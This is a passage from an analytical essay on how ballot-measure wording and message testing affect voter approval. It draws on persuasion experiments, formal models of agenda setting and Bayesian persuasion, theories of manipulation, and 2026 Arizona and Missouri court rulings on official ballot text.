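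Plain words seem to help a measure as well. The University of Florida's *Yes, No, or No Idea?* summarises a 2022 study by Hilary Shulman and colleagues, who showed people 40 measures from real statewide elections. The researchers chose measures with little press coverage and no obvious partisan slant. People were more likely to support measures with a larger share of common words, and more likely to oppose or skip those they found hard to read. The researchers' explanation is that people with no other information treat ease of reading as a sign that they like the proposal. The measures that did well in the study also tended to pass in the real elections. But the study compared different proposals, and simple or popular ones may be easier to describe in plain words, so the proposals' content could explain part of the pattern.

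If the explanation is right, making a text clearer will raise approval as a side effect, even among people who understand the policy no better than before. Familiar words can also mislead, as "death tax" does about who pays. Both effects should be greatest when voters know little else about the measure, and Burnett and Kogan's experiment on ballot language is consistent with this.

### What 617 campaign advertisements show

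Researchers usually test a pair of wordings because they suspect the choice will matter, so experiments like these probably overstate the effect of a typical change of wording. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) provides a better guide because it analyses a large set of tests that nobody had picked for their results. Swayable, a company that tests advertisements for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns, supplied its complete archive of tests of videos promoting or attacking candidates in 2018 and 2020, so the campaigns could not hold back disappointing results. The archive covers 146 experiments with 617 advertisements and about half a million respondents.

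In each experiment, researchers randomly assigned people to see either one of the campaign's advertisements or a public service announcement on an unrelated subject, such as smoking. Immediately afterwards, people rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to vote for the candidate, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. An advertisement's effect is the average rating from people who saw it minus the average from people who saw the announcement. "Downballot" races in the table are those for offices below the presidency.

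| Elections | Average effect on vote choice | Standard deviation of true effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 downballot | 2.3 points | 1.4 points |
| 2020 downballot | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 2020 presidential | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

(The text of the article gives the first standard deviation as 1.5, which *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects to 1.4.)

The right-hand column shows the estimated spread of the advertisements' true effects. Test scores vary more than true effects do, because luck raises some scores and lowers others, so Hewitt and colleagues estimated the variation that luck alone would produce and removed it. If the true effects roughly follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the 2020 downballot advertisements had effects between 0.7 and 1.7 points. The estimated spread for that group is uncertain, with a 95% interval from zero to 0.85,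 so the advertisements may even have been equally effective. The evidence that effects differed is stronger for the other two groups.

For a drafter, how much advertisements differ in their effects matters more than their average effect. The average effect compares an advertisement with no advertisement, but voters on a ballot measure always see some text, so testing can gain only the difference between the best available text and an ordinary one. In the 2020 downballot races, an advertisement one standard deviation better than average would have added half a point more than the average one on a 100-point scale. Hewitt and colleagues call such differences small but politically meaningful, since the standard deviation was typically about half the average effect. A campaign that finds an advertisement this good gets about 50% more persuasion from the same airtime.

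An expert would probably have struggled to pick the most effective advertisements without testing them. Hewitt and colleagues collected theories from political scientists and campaign professionals, and had students code every advertisement for features such as tone, emotion, speaker, use of facts and production quality. Features that worked in one set of elections usually failed to work in another. The most consistent result was that "pushier" advertisements made people like the candidate more in both sets of 2020 races, but they had no such consistent effect on vote choice. Together, the main features explained between 0% and 39% of the variation in effects on vote choice, depending on the election.

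The theories may be slightly better than the result suggests. The students often disagreed about how pushy an advertisement was, and a theory will look weak if the feature it concerns can't be measured reliably. Campaigns also hadn't varied the features at random, so an angry advertisement might have differed from a cheerful one in many other ways. Still, the result is a reason to doubt lists of "words that work", because a phrase that won last year's test may not win this year's.

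All these effects are also much larger than campaigns can expect outside a survey. The respondents answered straight after watching, before they had time to forget the advertisement or hear from the other side. In the simulations that accompany the article, Hewitt and colleagues assume that survey effects are about 100 times as large as effects in the field. The errata convert an average survey effect of 1.51 points, measured by counting people as for or against the candidate, into about 0.015 points in a real campaign, or 15 votes for every 100,000 people.

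Testing can still win a campaign more votes. The simulations start from an earlier estimate that television advertising wins one vote for every $200. A campaign with $5 million would gain 25,000 votes by broadcasting one untested advertisement, and about 15,000 more if it spent part of the money on making and testing several. A campaign with $1 million would gain 5,000 votes without testing and about 1,600 more with it. These figures depend on the assumption that the differences between advertisements shrink in the field by the same proportion as the average effect. As far as the researchers know, nobody has tested that assumption.

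Candidate advertisements are an imperfect guide to how much wording can change approval of a policy. Most voters already have a party, so their choice of candidate is hard to change, but many have no settled view about when judges should retire. Experiments with AI-written messages and conversations have sometimes found larger effects than the advertisements had. The advertisements also differed in their arguments, images and music, so wording alone doesn't explain the variation in their effects. That variation is still one of the few estimates of how much real, professionally made messages differ in effect, and it is good enough to estimate what a drafter gains by choosing the best of many.

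### Choosing the best of many drafts

Suppose a drafter can write any number of drafts, and their true effects on approval follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the mean of 1.2 points and standard deviation of 0.5 points from the 2020 downballot races. A draft picked at random raises approval by 1.2 points on average. If the drafter writes ten and a perfect test identifies the best, how much does that one raise approval on average?

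The answer depends on how far the highest of several random draws tends to lie above the mean. For a normal distribution, the highest of 10 lies 1.54 standard deviations above it on average, the highest of 100 lies 2.51 above it, and the highest of 1,000 lies 3.24 above it. The best of 10 drafts is therefore worth, on average,

1.2 + 1.54 × 0.5 = 1.97,

or about 2.0 points. The best of 1,000 is worth 1.2 + 3.24 × 0.5, or about 2.8 points. Most of the gain comes from the first few drafts. A hundred times as much writing, from 10 drafts to 1,000, adds less than one further point.

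Real tests are not perfect. Suppose that each draft's score is its true effect plus a random error, and that the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the same as the true effects. When two independent quantities are added together, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up. The variance of the scores is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and their standard deviation is the square root of that, about 0.71. The highest of ten scores will therefore average

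1.2 + 1.54 × 0.71 = 2.29,

so the winning draft appears to be worth 2.3 points, which is more than the best draft would really be worth under a perfect test.

The winning draft is usually both good and lucky. Here the true effects supply half of the variance in the scores, so on average half of the winner's lead is real. The winner appears to be 1.09 points above the mean of 1.2, so its true effect is about 1.2 + 0.54, or 1.7 points. The other 0.5 points or so of its lead was luck and will disappear when the public sees the text.

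| Number of drafts | Worth of the winner with a perfect test | Apparent worth with an error of 0.5 | True worth with an error of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 2.3 |

The gap between the last two columns grows with the number of drafts, because more drafts give more chances for one to score high by luck. Anyone who reports the winner's score from the test that selected it will overstate its approval, even unintentionally. Testing the winner again on new people avoids this, because their responses played no part in choosing it.

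An error of 0.5 points is also optimistic for a survey. On a yes-or-no question that divides people about evenly, the standard error in points is 50 divided by the square root of the number of respondents, so reaching 0.5 takes 10,000 people for each draft. Researchers need fewer if they adjust for each person's party and other characteristics, but the 2020 downballot advertisements had only about 350 viewers each. If the error were three times the true spread, the winner of ten drafts would appear to be worth 3.6 points but really be worth about 1.4, barely better than a draft picked at random.

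Testing 1,000 drafts to an error of 0.5 points could take as many as ten million interviews, which no campaign can afford. A reward model avoids that cost, but this arithmetic requires independent errors, and the model's errors may not be independent. If it overrates a phrase, it will overrate every draft that contains the phrase, and a drafter who searches more drafts will find more that benefit from the mistake.

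The spread between drafts matters more than their number. With 10 drafts, doubling the standard deviation from 0.5 to 1 raises approval for the best one by as much as increasing the number of drafts to nearly 600. The spread may be very small if the drafter can only choose between near-synonyms for the same clear policy. It may be much larger if the drafter can leave out the status quo, as the Pennsylvania ballot did, or replace one vague value with another. These estimates also assume a normal distribution. That assumption matters most for the best of 1,000 drafts, which is too far into the tail to check reliably with data from a few hundred advertisements.

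Selecting for approval also leaves the drafter room to pursue other aims. Out of 1,000 drafts in the example, about 160 would have approval at least one standard deviation above average. The drafter could pick any of these for reasons unrelated to approval, such as a clause that suits the client, and the ratifiers would still like it better than a typical draft.

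## Can people be led to approve what is bad for them without being lied to?

Yes, they can. Economists have built models in which a proposer wins approval from people who end up worse off, even though those people reason perfectly and every statement they receive is true. The models are simple enough to work through by hand, and they show where the proposer's power comes from and what limits it. Political theorists disagree about whether such a proposer is manipulating people.

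### A budget that voters can only accept or refuse

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies officials who write a budget and put it to a public vote. It calls such an official the agenda setter and assumes that the setter wants to spend as much as possible. A school superintendent might want this because they sincerely believe in education or because they enjoy running a large department. Voters know exactly what the setter is offering and what will happen if they refuse.

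The median voter is the one in the middle when voters are ordered by the budget each would like best. Suppose this voter's ideal budget is 50, the status quo is 20, the setter wants 100, and the voter dislikes overspending and underspending equally. The status quo is 30 too low, so the voter will accept any budget up to 80, which is 30 too high. The setter proposes 80, and it passes. If two candidates had competed for this voter instead, both would have had to offer about 50.

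The highest budget that can pass is twice the voter's ideal minus the fallback. If the ideal is 50, that is 60 with a fallback of 40 and 100 with a fallback of zero, so a worse fallback gives the setter more power. Fallbacks can be arbitrary. In Oregon, the amount a school district could raise without a vote depended on its tax base in 1916, and in many districts it was zero. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that districts with a low base would spend more than the rest, other things being equal. They also concluded that most voters may be better off when officials can levy some tax without asking them, because the schools could then stay open after a no vote.

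The median voter in this model never ends up worse off than under the status quo, but misleading wording can remove that protection. Suppose a title gives the sum to be borrowed but leaves out the interest, so that a proposal worth 90 looks like 80. It passes, and the voter gets a budget 40 away from the ideal instead of 30, even though every word of the title may be true. Making the status quo look worse has the same effect, since a voter who thinks rejecting the proposal means a budget of 10 will accept 90. A setter who does both can pass the full 100, because it looks like 90 to that voter.

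Lupia (1992), in *Busy Voters, Agenda Control, and the Power of Information*, asked what happens if voters can't see exactly what is on offer. The setter then has no reason to compromise. If voters can't tell a budget of 80 from one of 100, offering 80 wins no extra votes, so the setter proposes 100. Whether it passes depends on what voters expect. Suppose the median voter, whose ideal is 50, thinks every budget from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The voter then expects the proposal to be 25 away from the ideal on average, closer than the status quo, which is 30 away. Voting yes is sensible given what the voter knows, but it produces a budget that is 50 away, worse than the status quo.

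Voters may not need much information to protect themselves. In Lupia's model, a voter who learns only that the setter wants 100 can work out that the proposal is 100 and refuse it. It also helps to know that someone paid a lot to get a measure onto the ballot, because nobody would pay much for a tiny change. In Lupia's laboratory elections, the option that a fully informed majority would have chosen won 22 of 40 elections when voters had no such clue, 69 of 80 when they knew that proposing was costly, and 37 of 40 when they had complete information.

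These are models of a single vote. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a setter who can make a new proposal after each vote, adapted to whatever the last vote put in place. The setter then gets her favourite outcome from any starting point, even though the voters know that more proposals may follow and take this into account. This requires a rich enough set of possible policies, such as all the ways of dividing money among several groups. It wouldn't work for a single budget figure, because once spending had reached 50 a majority would refuse any increase.

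### An honest investigation designed to convict

A proposer may also control what people can find out. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses which forensic tests to order and what to ask witnesses, but he must report the result honestly, and the judge knows how he investigated.

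If the prosecutor finds out nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If he finds out everything, she convicts 30%. His best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for three in seven of the innocent ones. For 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Result points to guilt | Result points to innocence | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
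| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

When the result points to guilt, the chance that the defendant is guilty is 30 in 60, just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, knowing that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. He can't get any more convictions than this, because if the investigation pointed to guilt for even one more innocent person, the chance of guilt would fall below half and she would acquit everyone.

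The judge is right in 70 cases, convicting 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 innocent ones. She would also have been right in 70 if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation. So she is no worse off than if she had known nothing, but much worse off than with a full investigation, which would have made her right every time. The 30 innocent people she convicts do far worse, and they have no say in the verdict.

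A stricter judge would get better evidence. If she convicted only when she was 90% sure, the prosecutor could mix only about 3 innocent people in with the 30 guilty ones, and she would be right about 97 times in 100. But she would have to be bound by the stricter standard. Otherwise the prosecutor could bring her cases with even odds of guilt, and she would again have no reason to refuse to convict.

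Wording can play the same part as the investigation. In one of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a school gives coarse grades so that employers can't tell very good students from fairly good ones. Similarly, a council could call school repairs "essential" whenever its engineers think they are urgent, and sometimes when they don't. Voters who know how loosely the council uses the word still learn something from it, and the calculation is the same as the prosecutor's. But if voters believe "essential" always means urgent, the council can use the word every time.

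To design the best investigation, the prosecutor has to know what share of defendants are guilty. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. The guilty share could be as low as 20%, if every conviction was a close call and every acquittal was certain, or as high as almost 70%, if every conviction was certain and every acquittal was a close call. An AI drafter that learns from records of what people approved has a similar problem, because the records show how often people said yes but not how sure they were.

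### A true statement that wins every vote and leaves every voter worse off

A group can be easier to exploit than a single judge, since a proposer who needs only a majority can win over different people with different facts. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Persuading Voters*, give an example with three voters and three equally likely situations. If the proposal fails, everyone gets zero. If it passes, one voter gains and two lose:

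| Voter | Situation a | Situation b | Situation c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | +1.1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | −1 | +1.1 | −1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | +1.1 |

Suppose three districts vote on a tax for a new school before anyone knows which district will get it. The district that gets the school gains 1.1, and the other two lose 1 each. Each voter's expected payoff is (1.1 − 1 − 1) / 3 = −0.3, so all three vote no. If they knew the site, the proposal would still fail because the two losing districts would vote no.

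Now suppose a politician who wants the school built commissions a survey that rules out one of the two losing districts, chosen at random, and reveals nothing else. If it rules out C, voter C is certain to lose 1 and votes no. Voters A and B each have an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1, an expected gain of (1.1 − 1) / 2 = 0.05, so both vote yes and the proposal passes two to one.

The same thing happens if the survey rules out A or B, so the proposal always passes. One of the two people who vote yes always turns out to be a loser, even though yes was the better vote for both given what they knew. The findings of the politician's survey are true, but before the survey each voter expects to lose 0.3, whereas without it each would have got zero.

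Alonso and Câmara prove more generally that if a proposal needs *k* votes, and *k* is less than the number of voters, at most *k* − 1 voters can gain from the politician's influence. With 101 voters and a simple majority, at most 50 gain, and at least 51 end up no better off, and possibly worse off, than with no information. If 51 voters did gain, the politician could make the information a little less precise, keep their votes and pass the proposal more often.

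The voters in the school example have opposed interests, but this isn't necessary. In a second example, there are three possible situations. Voters A, B and C would all approve the proposal in the same one, and they agree which of the other two is worse. They differ only in how they weigh the two bad situations against each other. The politician can still design an investigation with one result that persuades A and C and another that persuades B and C, leaving A and B worse off on average.

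### Requiring more than a simple majority

If the school tax needed a unanimous vote, it would fail and everyone would get zero instead of losing 0.3 on average. Alonso and Câmara show that under unanimity the politician's information can't leave any voter worse off on average than having no information, because each voter has a veto. They also show that requiring more votes can make the politician supply better information, much as the stricter judge gets better evidence from the prosecutor.

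Suppose 30 of every 100 proposals are good, and three voters would approve the good ones and reject the bad ones if they could tell which were which. One voter wants to be at least 50% sure a proposal is good before approving it, another 70%, and the most cautious 90%. Under majority rule, the politician has to satisfy the voter who wants to be 70% sure, and can pass about 13 bad proposals along with the 30 good ones. Under unanimity, the politician has to satisfy the most cautious voter, and can pass only about 3 bad proposals. Even the least cautious voter is better off under unanimity, because all the good proposals still pass and fewer bad ones do.

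Alonso and Câmara attach conditions to this result. They assume an odd number of voters, most of whom would reject the proposal without more information. A majority of voters is then at least as well off under unanimity as under simple majority rule. For the same to hold for every threshold in between, the voters must also rank the possible situations in the same order from best to worst. If they also agree on which situations justify approval, each one-vote increase in the threshold leaves every voter at least as well off.

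Without that last agreement, a higher threshold can block good proposals. Each voter has a preferred threshold, above which the rule rejects too many proposals that the voter would want. If most people were ready to approve a measure anyway, requiring unanimity may only let a few people block it. The benefit also depends on the politician having better information to offer. If nobody can learn more about a proposal, raising the threshold only makes it more likely to fail.

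Voters might do better still by keeping simple majority rule and vowing to reject any proposal that comes without a full investigation. But Alonso and Câmara doubt that voters would keep this vow, which is harder to enforce than a voting rule. If a politician brought very good but incomplete evidence, the majority would want to approve the proposal.

### What the models assume and leave out

Little (2023), in an overview of formal models of persuasion, considers only people who are fully rational and understand the speaker's strategy. Alonso and Câmara also assume that all voters see the same result, agree on what it means and know nothing relevant that the others don't, and that the politician can't hide an unwelcome result. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend this last assumption for some settings, such as American courts, where prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused.

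Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that letting the prosecutor withhold results would make no difference, as long as the judge knows what he investigated and can verify what he tells her. She would treat silence as bad news. Few voters know how many titles a campaign tried or what it chose not to study, so a campaign can mislead them in ways that wouldn't work on the judge.

In other respects the models may exaggerate the danger. In the models, the proposer has no opponents, no journalists report on the proposal, and voters can't investigate it themselves or talk it over before they vote.

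The models also can't explain effects of wording alone, such as why people might prefer one of two equally informative names for a tax. A rational voter who gets the same information from two descriptions will vote the same way on both. The models may help explain why Pennsylvania's ballot question did so well when it left out the judges' current retirement age, because the omission changed what voters knew.

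### When is tested wording manipulation?

The case against approval won by message testing is a short argument:

1. People's approval gives a proposal authority only to the extent that it depends on what the proposal does.
2. Choosing the wording that wins the most approval makes approval depend less on what the proposal does.
3. Approval won in this way therefore carries less authority.

A measure that confused voters pass is still law, so someone might object to the first premise by saying that people have a right to decide badly. But politicians usually cite a vote as evidence that the public wants the policy, not just that it is legally binding. If the same voters would have approved the opposite policy under an equally attractive title, their approval is not evidence that they want this one.

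The arithmetic of picking the draft with the highest approval helps make the second premise precise. Suppose each draft's approval is the sum of one amount that depends on the policy and another that depends on the wording. If every draft describes the same policy, the first amount is the same for all of them, so the winner's lead comes only from its wording or from luck in the test and is no evidence that people like the policy. If the drafts also differ in content, part of the lead is evidence that people like the winner's policy. That part would be half the lead on average if the two amounts were independent and normally distributed with equal spread, and the test measured approval perfectly.

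But a draft that wins entirely because of its wording may have won by being clearer rather than by being misleading. To tell the difference, we need a standard for what approval should be. The best known is the full-information standard, by which approval should be what it would be if voters were well informed. Zaller's definition of manipulation rests on this standard.

Suppose that 53% of voters would support a $40 million school loan if they were fully informed, and that a council tests three titles:

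| Title | Support | Distance from informed support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A legal title that doesn't mention schools | 44% | 9 points |
| A title that gives the amount and the purpose | 52% | 1 point |
| A title about leaking roofs and unsafe wiring | 61% | 8 points |

Switching from the legal title to the plain one raises support and brings it closer to what informed voters would think. Switching to the title about roofs raises support again but takes it further away. A drafter who looks only at approval will make both changes. The second premise is therefore false of the first change and true of the second. It needs an added condition, which is that the drafter selects for approval without checking what people understand. (Even the plain title could reach 52% with some of the wrong people saying yes, so a matching total doesn't prove that individual voters understood.)

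By Zaller's standard, people in these models can be manipulated without hearing anything false. The voter who accepts a budget of 90 because the title leaves out the interest would refuse it if fully informed, and two of the three districts would refuse the school tax if they knew the site. The judge is a mixed case, because the investigation leads her to convict 60 people she would otherwise acquit, of whom 30 are guilty and 30 are innocent.

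The standard is hard to apply outside models. *Pathologies of Studying Public Opinion, Political Communication, and Democratic Responsiveness* (Druckman, 2013) reviews four problems with judging opinions by how informed they are. Most citizens know too little about politics to count as informed. Some scholars reply that citizens don't need to be, since they elect representatives to do that work for them. Others think that people can reach the opinions they would hold if informed by using shortcuts, such as following a group they trust, though shortcuts can also mislead them. Finally, researchers disagree on how to measure political knowledge, and the results change considerably with the format of the questions.

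These problems matter less for a single ballot measure than for public opinion in general. It is hard to say what a well-informed citizen should know about politics, but much easier to list what someone voting on a loan should know, starting with its cost, its purpose and what happens if voters reject it. Nobody can write a complete list in advance for an AI system's values, because a principle such as "respect people's autonomy" affects a vast number of conversations.

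### Preferences that campaigns create

The full-information standard is based on what people would favour if they knew more, taking their basic wants as given. In *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, Lisa Disch (2011) challenges the idea that democracy starts from given preferences. She describes a "dilemma of democratic competence": we expect governments to respond to what citizens want, but researchers find that what citizens want depends on the context, including what politicians have told them. In a passage that Druckman quotes, she writes that people form coherent and fairly stable preferences through messages that political elites send for their own competitive purposes. She blames the dilemma on scholars' expectations, not on any defect in mass politics.

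In the Democracy Paradox interview *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership* (2022), Disch gave the example of leaded petrol. Americans in the 1970s didn't wake up thinking about the lead in their petrol. Political leaders and campaigners thought about it for them and persuaded them to pay more for unleaded. She argued that people who organise without such help are most likely to be the wealthiest, defending their property, so she is willing to tolerate more of "what might look like manipulation" to bring everyone else into politics.

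Disch's point is a good reply to anyone who thinks approval counts only if it expresses a wish people already had. By that test, the support for unleaded petrol wouldn't count. But the first premise of the argument against message testing requires only that approval depend on what the proposal does, and a person can acquire a new wish from a campaign and still understand the proposal. Drivers who learned about lead from campaigners could know that unleaded petrol cost more and decide that it was worth it. Disch's point makes it harder to say what people "really" want, but it doesn't justify a title that hides the price.

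Disch also condemns some conduct as manipulation. Her example is how the American and British governments went to war in Iraq. Citing the journalist Mark Danner, she says they had already decided on war when they gave Saddam Hussein an ultimatum and looked for weapons, as if the outcome were still open. She considers this worse than lying because they staged it to win public support.

By this test, a campaign can use crafted talk without manipulating anyone, as long as it is open about its position. When Luntz's Republicans attacked Obama's health reform, it was clear that they had already decided to oppose it. A council comes much closer to what Disch condemns if it settles on a $40 million loan and then holds "consultation evenings" to find the best phrase for it. So does an AI developer that asks people to ratify a set of values after it has trained the model on them and has no intention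 of changing anything.

Disch's own measure of legitimacy is what she calls reflexivity, which is roughly how well the political system as a whole draws out and responds to objections from the people it represents. This suggests that a tested phrase is less worrying where people can easily object to it than where they see it once and answer yes or no. But we can't use reflexivity to determine whether a particular title is misleading.

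### Does the approval survive its consequences?

The American pollster Daniel Yankelovich proposed a more practical test in *Coming to Public Judgment* (1991). He argued that the quality of an opinion should be judged by whether it is stable, whether it is consistent with the person's other views, and whether the person accepts responsibility for its consequences, rather than by how much the person knows. A pollster can test the third criterion by asking a question, explaining what the person's answer would lead to, and asking again.

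For the school loan, the council would first test its two leading titles on separate halves of a sample and find 52% and 61% support. It would then tell everyone what the loan would cost a typical household each year, what it would pay for and what would happen to the schools without it. If both groups ended up at 52%, the extra nine points came from people who changed their minds once they knew the consequences. If both ended up at 61%, the title about roofs had probably drawn attention to something people care about when they know the facts.

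This test avoids the main difficulties with the other two approaches, because the council doesn't have to guess what a perfectly informed public would think, and the test works whether or not people had an opinion before the campaign began. Schoenberg's survey on the estate tax comes close to such a test, although it compared different people instead of asking the same ones twice. Support was far higher among people who were told who pays the tax, so apparently many opponents would have changed their minds if they had known this.

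An opinion can survive opposing arguments without being sound, however. Druckman describes a month-long experiment in which he and his colleagues had people read a strong argument for or against universal health care. Some read nothing more on the subject until the end of the month, when they received the opposite argument. They had forgotten the first argument and followed the second. Others saw the first argument repeated in the weeks between, or could choose what to read and chose articles that agreed with it. These people rejected the opposite argument. The researchers had assigned the first argument at random, so these people would presumably have defended the opposite view just as firmly if they had started with the other argument.

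People can therefore keep an opinion either because they have weighed the consequences or because they have stopped listening. To tell these apart, a pollster has to check that respondents took in the new facts, for instance by asking them afterwards what the loan would cost. The pollster should also tell some respondents the consequences before showing them any title. If this group ends up less favourable than the group that saw the title first, the title probably made the second group resist what they were told.

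Someone also has to choose which consequences to mention, and that choice can be abused in the same way as the title. People may abandon a loan if they are told only about the cost, even if they would support it if they also knew about the wiring. Luntz's question about a cheaper government health plan with fewer benefits shows how far a pollster can steer answers by choosing which consequences to mention.

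A pollster can also only tell people about consequences that somebody has looked into. In the school-site example, the voters would have refused the tax if they had known where the school was going, but the politician had commissioned a survey that would never reveal the location. Explaining all the known facts to the two yes voters wouldn't have changed their votes, because finding out the location required a different survey, which only the politician could order.

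## Who controls the wording that voters see on the ballot?

A public official usually writes the ballot wording, and in the United States that official is often an elected politician with views about the measure. Ballot wording matters more than a campaign's slogans because every voter sees it and many take it for a neutral description. Many democracies therefore try to prevent the side that wants a particular result from writing it, or let a court correct it. American courts corrected ballot wording several times in 2026, and their rulings show how this safeguard works and where it fails.

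### Who writes the official text

In the United States, responsibility for ballot wording varies by state, and two offices sometimes share it, according to *Ballot measure readability scores, 2020* by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. Arrangements vary even more in other countries.

| Place | Who writes the text | What can happen if it is bad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arizona | The secretary of state writes the title and the attorney general approves it. A committee of legislators writes the explanation in the voters' pamphlet. | A court can order a rewrite |
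| Massachusetts | The attorney general writes the summary | The state's highest court can keep the measure off the ballot, but can't order a new summary |
| Missouri | The secretary of state, or the legislature for some of its own proposals | A court can order a new summary or write one |
| United Kingdom | Legislators set the question | The Electoral Commission tests the question and recommends changes |
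| Switzerland | The government writes the explanation in the official booklet | The Federal Supreme Court can annul the vote |

When someone other than a measure's sponsor writes the ballot text, that writer may still have a stake in the result. Arizona's legislators write the explanation of every statewide measure, including those they put on the ballot and those that citizens propose against their wishes. Jacobs and Shapiro argue that crafted talk works better against a proposal than for one, so an official who dislikes a measure can hurt it at least as much as its sponsor could help it.

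### What the law demands

Arizona law requires an "impartial analysis" of each measure. Protect Education, Accountability Now's *Verified Complaint for Special Action, Mandamus, and Injunctive Relief* (2026) quotes the main conclusions from decades of state court rulings on what that means. An analysis must be free from any misleading tendency, "whether of amplification, of omission, or of fallacy". Even an accurate statement can break the rule if it is argumentative or has a partisan slant. The standard therefore covers omissions that a ban on false statements would miss, such as a title that gives the sum to be borrowed but leaves out the interest.

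The Massachusetts constitution requires a "fair, concise summary". The state's highest court takes "fair" to mean that the summary isn't one-sided and is complete enough to give voters the main outlines of the measure. The best-known standard in Europe comes from the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law. Its *Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2007) says that a question must be clear, must not mislead and must not suggest an answer, and that voters must know what effect the referendum will have. A question like Pennsylvania's, which omitted the judges' current retirement age, would probably not meet that last requirement.

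Judges usually apply these standards leniently. In a 2024 order, the Arizona Supreme Court said it asks whether "reasonable minds could conclude" that the legislators obeyed the law, not whether a court could write something better. The case concerned an initiative to protect abortion rights. The legislators' analysis used the phrase "unborn human being" to describe the state's existing 15-week limit, and the initiative's sponsors wanted "fetus" instead. A trial judge agreed with the sponsors, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling and later explained its reasons in *Arizona for Abortion Access v. Montenegro, et al* (2025).

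The House Speaker, a Republican, said the analysis helped voters understand current law, while the abortion-rights campaign called the phrase "a watchword for anti-abortion advocates", as KJZZ (2024) reported. Both had a point. The phrase comes from the statute, so the legislators were describing the law in its own terms. But if explanations can always borrow the wording of existing law, the politicians who wrote that law also choose the vocabulary for any later attempt to change it. (The initiative passed by a wide margin anyway.)

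The Journalist's Resource's *State ballot questions and the power of wording* reports that Hastings and Cann found a gap of about 12 points between two titles for the same marriage measure, and concluded that every title has some frame. No judge, then, could have found a word that satisfied everyone, which is a reason for courts to tolerate a range of wordings. That tolerance also gives an official some room to pick the most damaging or most flattering wording within the range.

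### Two Arizona rulings in one week

In August 2026 the Arizona Supreme Court threw out one official text and, six days later, refused to touch another.

The rejected text was the legislators' explanation of Proposition 212, a citizens' initiative. Arizona gives families public money to spend on private education. The initiative would have required background checks for participating schools and set an income limit of $150,000 for some families. Republicans, who hold a majority on the committee that writes the explanations, opposed the initiative. According to the sponsors' complaint, the committee's staff prepared a draft, and the majority then voted down the Democrats' amendments and passed its own.

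According to the finished explanation, the initiative would give the sponsors "the power to sue the families and private schools that participate in the program". The sponsors replied that it gave them standing in court but no right to sue participants. They also complained that the explanation mentioned only one of eleven exemptions from the income limit and left out the one for military families.

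Riley and Fischer (2026), in *Arizona Supreme Court rejects GOP-written Prop. 212 explanation*, report that the court found the explanation "argumentative, speculative, and non-neutral". According to the campaign's own newsletter, sosaz's *protect education trial updates*, Chief Justice Ann Scott Timmer wrote that it gave only the opponents' reading of the measure and would wrongly have told voters that the sponsors could sue families. The safeguard clearly worked here. The pamphlet goes to every household with a registered voter, so the mistake would have reached a very large audience and appeared officially neutral.

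But the correction never affected a vote. Ballotpedia reports that Proposition 212 lost its place on the ballot on 18 August, five days after the ruling, following a separate dispute over its petition signatures.

The next day the court ruled on Proposition 144, a set of election rules that the Republican-controlled legislature had referred to voters. This time Adrian Fontes, the Democratic secretary of state, had written the ballot language, and conservative lawyers were asking for the rewrite. *Court OKs ballot language on election law initiative* (Fischer, 2026) describes two complaints. Fontes had written that the measure "may make it harder to challenge election laws", which the challengers called a prediction he had no right to make. He had also left out two provisions that would state in the Arizona constitution that only citizens may vote.

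All the justices let the prediction stand. A lower court had found that Fontes could describe a measure's potential effects. This is slightly hard to reconcile with the ruling on Proposition 212, in which the court objected to speculation. The rulings probably differ because Fontes wrote "may" about an effect that was at least plausible, while the legislators described a power to sue that the initiative didn't grant.

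Fontes defended the omission by arguing that he had only 50 words and that the citizenship provisions were not among the measure's principal ones. Two justices disagreed and would have ordered him to mention them. The majority did not decide whether he had to, because it held that the challengers had suffered no personal and immediate harm and so had no right to sue. It added that the title was "not false or clearly misleading" and that the law leaves the exact wording to the secretary.

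Arizona already allowed only citizens to vote, so the provisions would have changed little. They were also probably the most popular part of the measure, so a message tester would want them in the title. Leaving them out gave voters a better idea of what would change but a worse idea of what the measure contained. A 50-word limit forces someone to make that choice, and here that person belonged to the party that opposed the measure.

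The ruling on who may sue could matter more than the ruling on the title. If ordinary voters can't challenge a misleading title, the legal standard protects them only when someone with more at stake sues.

Fontes lost another case that month, when the Maricopa County Superior Court (2026) found that his title for Proposition 145 broke the law by referring to Proposition 212. The judge ruled on 7 August, a week after the opening briefs. Such short deadlines are normal, because officials finish the text in summer and printers need it soon afterwards. Short deadlines favour whoever wrote the text first, since a court with little time has good reason to change as little as possible.

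### When judges order a rewrite

Missouri's courts have been more willing to intervene. In 2023 the Republican secretary of state, Jay Ashcroft, wrote in ballot summaries that a set of abortion-rights initiatives would "allow for dangerous, unregulated, and unrestricted abortions, from conception to live birth". A trial judge replaced the summaries, and an appeals court largely upheld the new ones, finding that Ashcroft's were full of partisan language.

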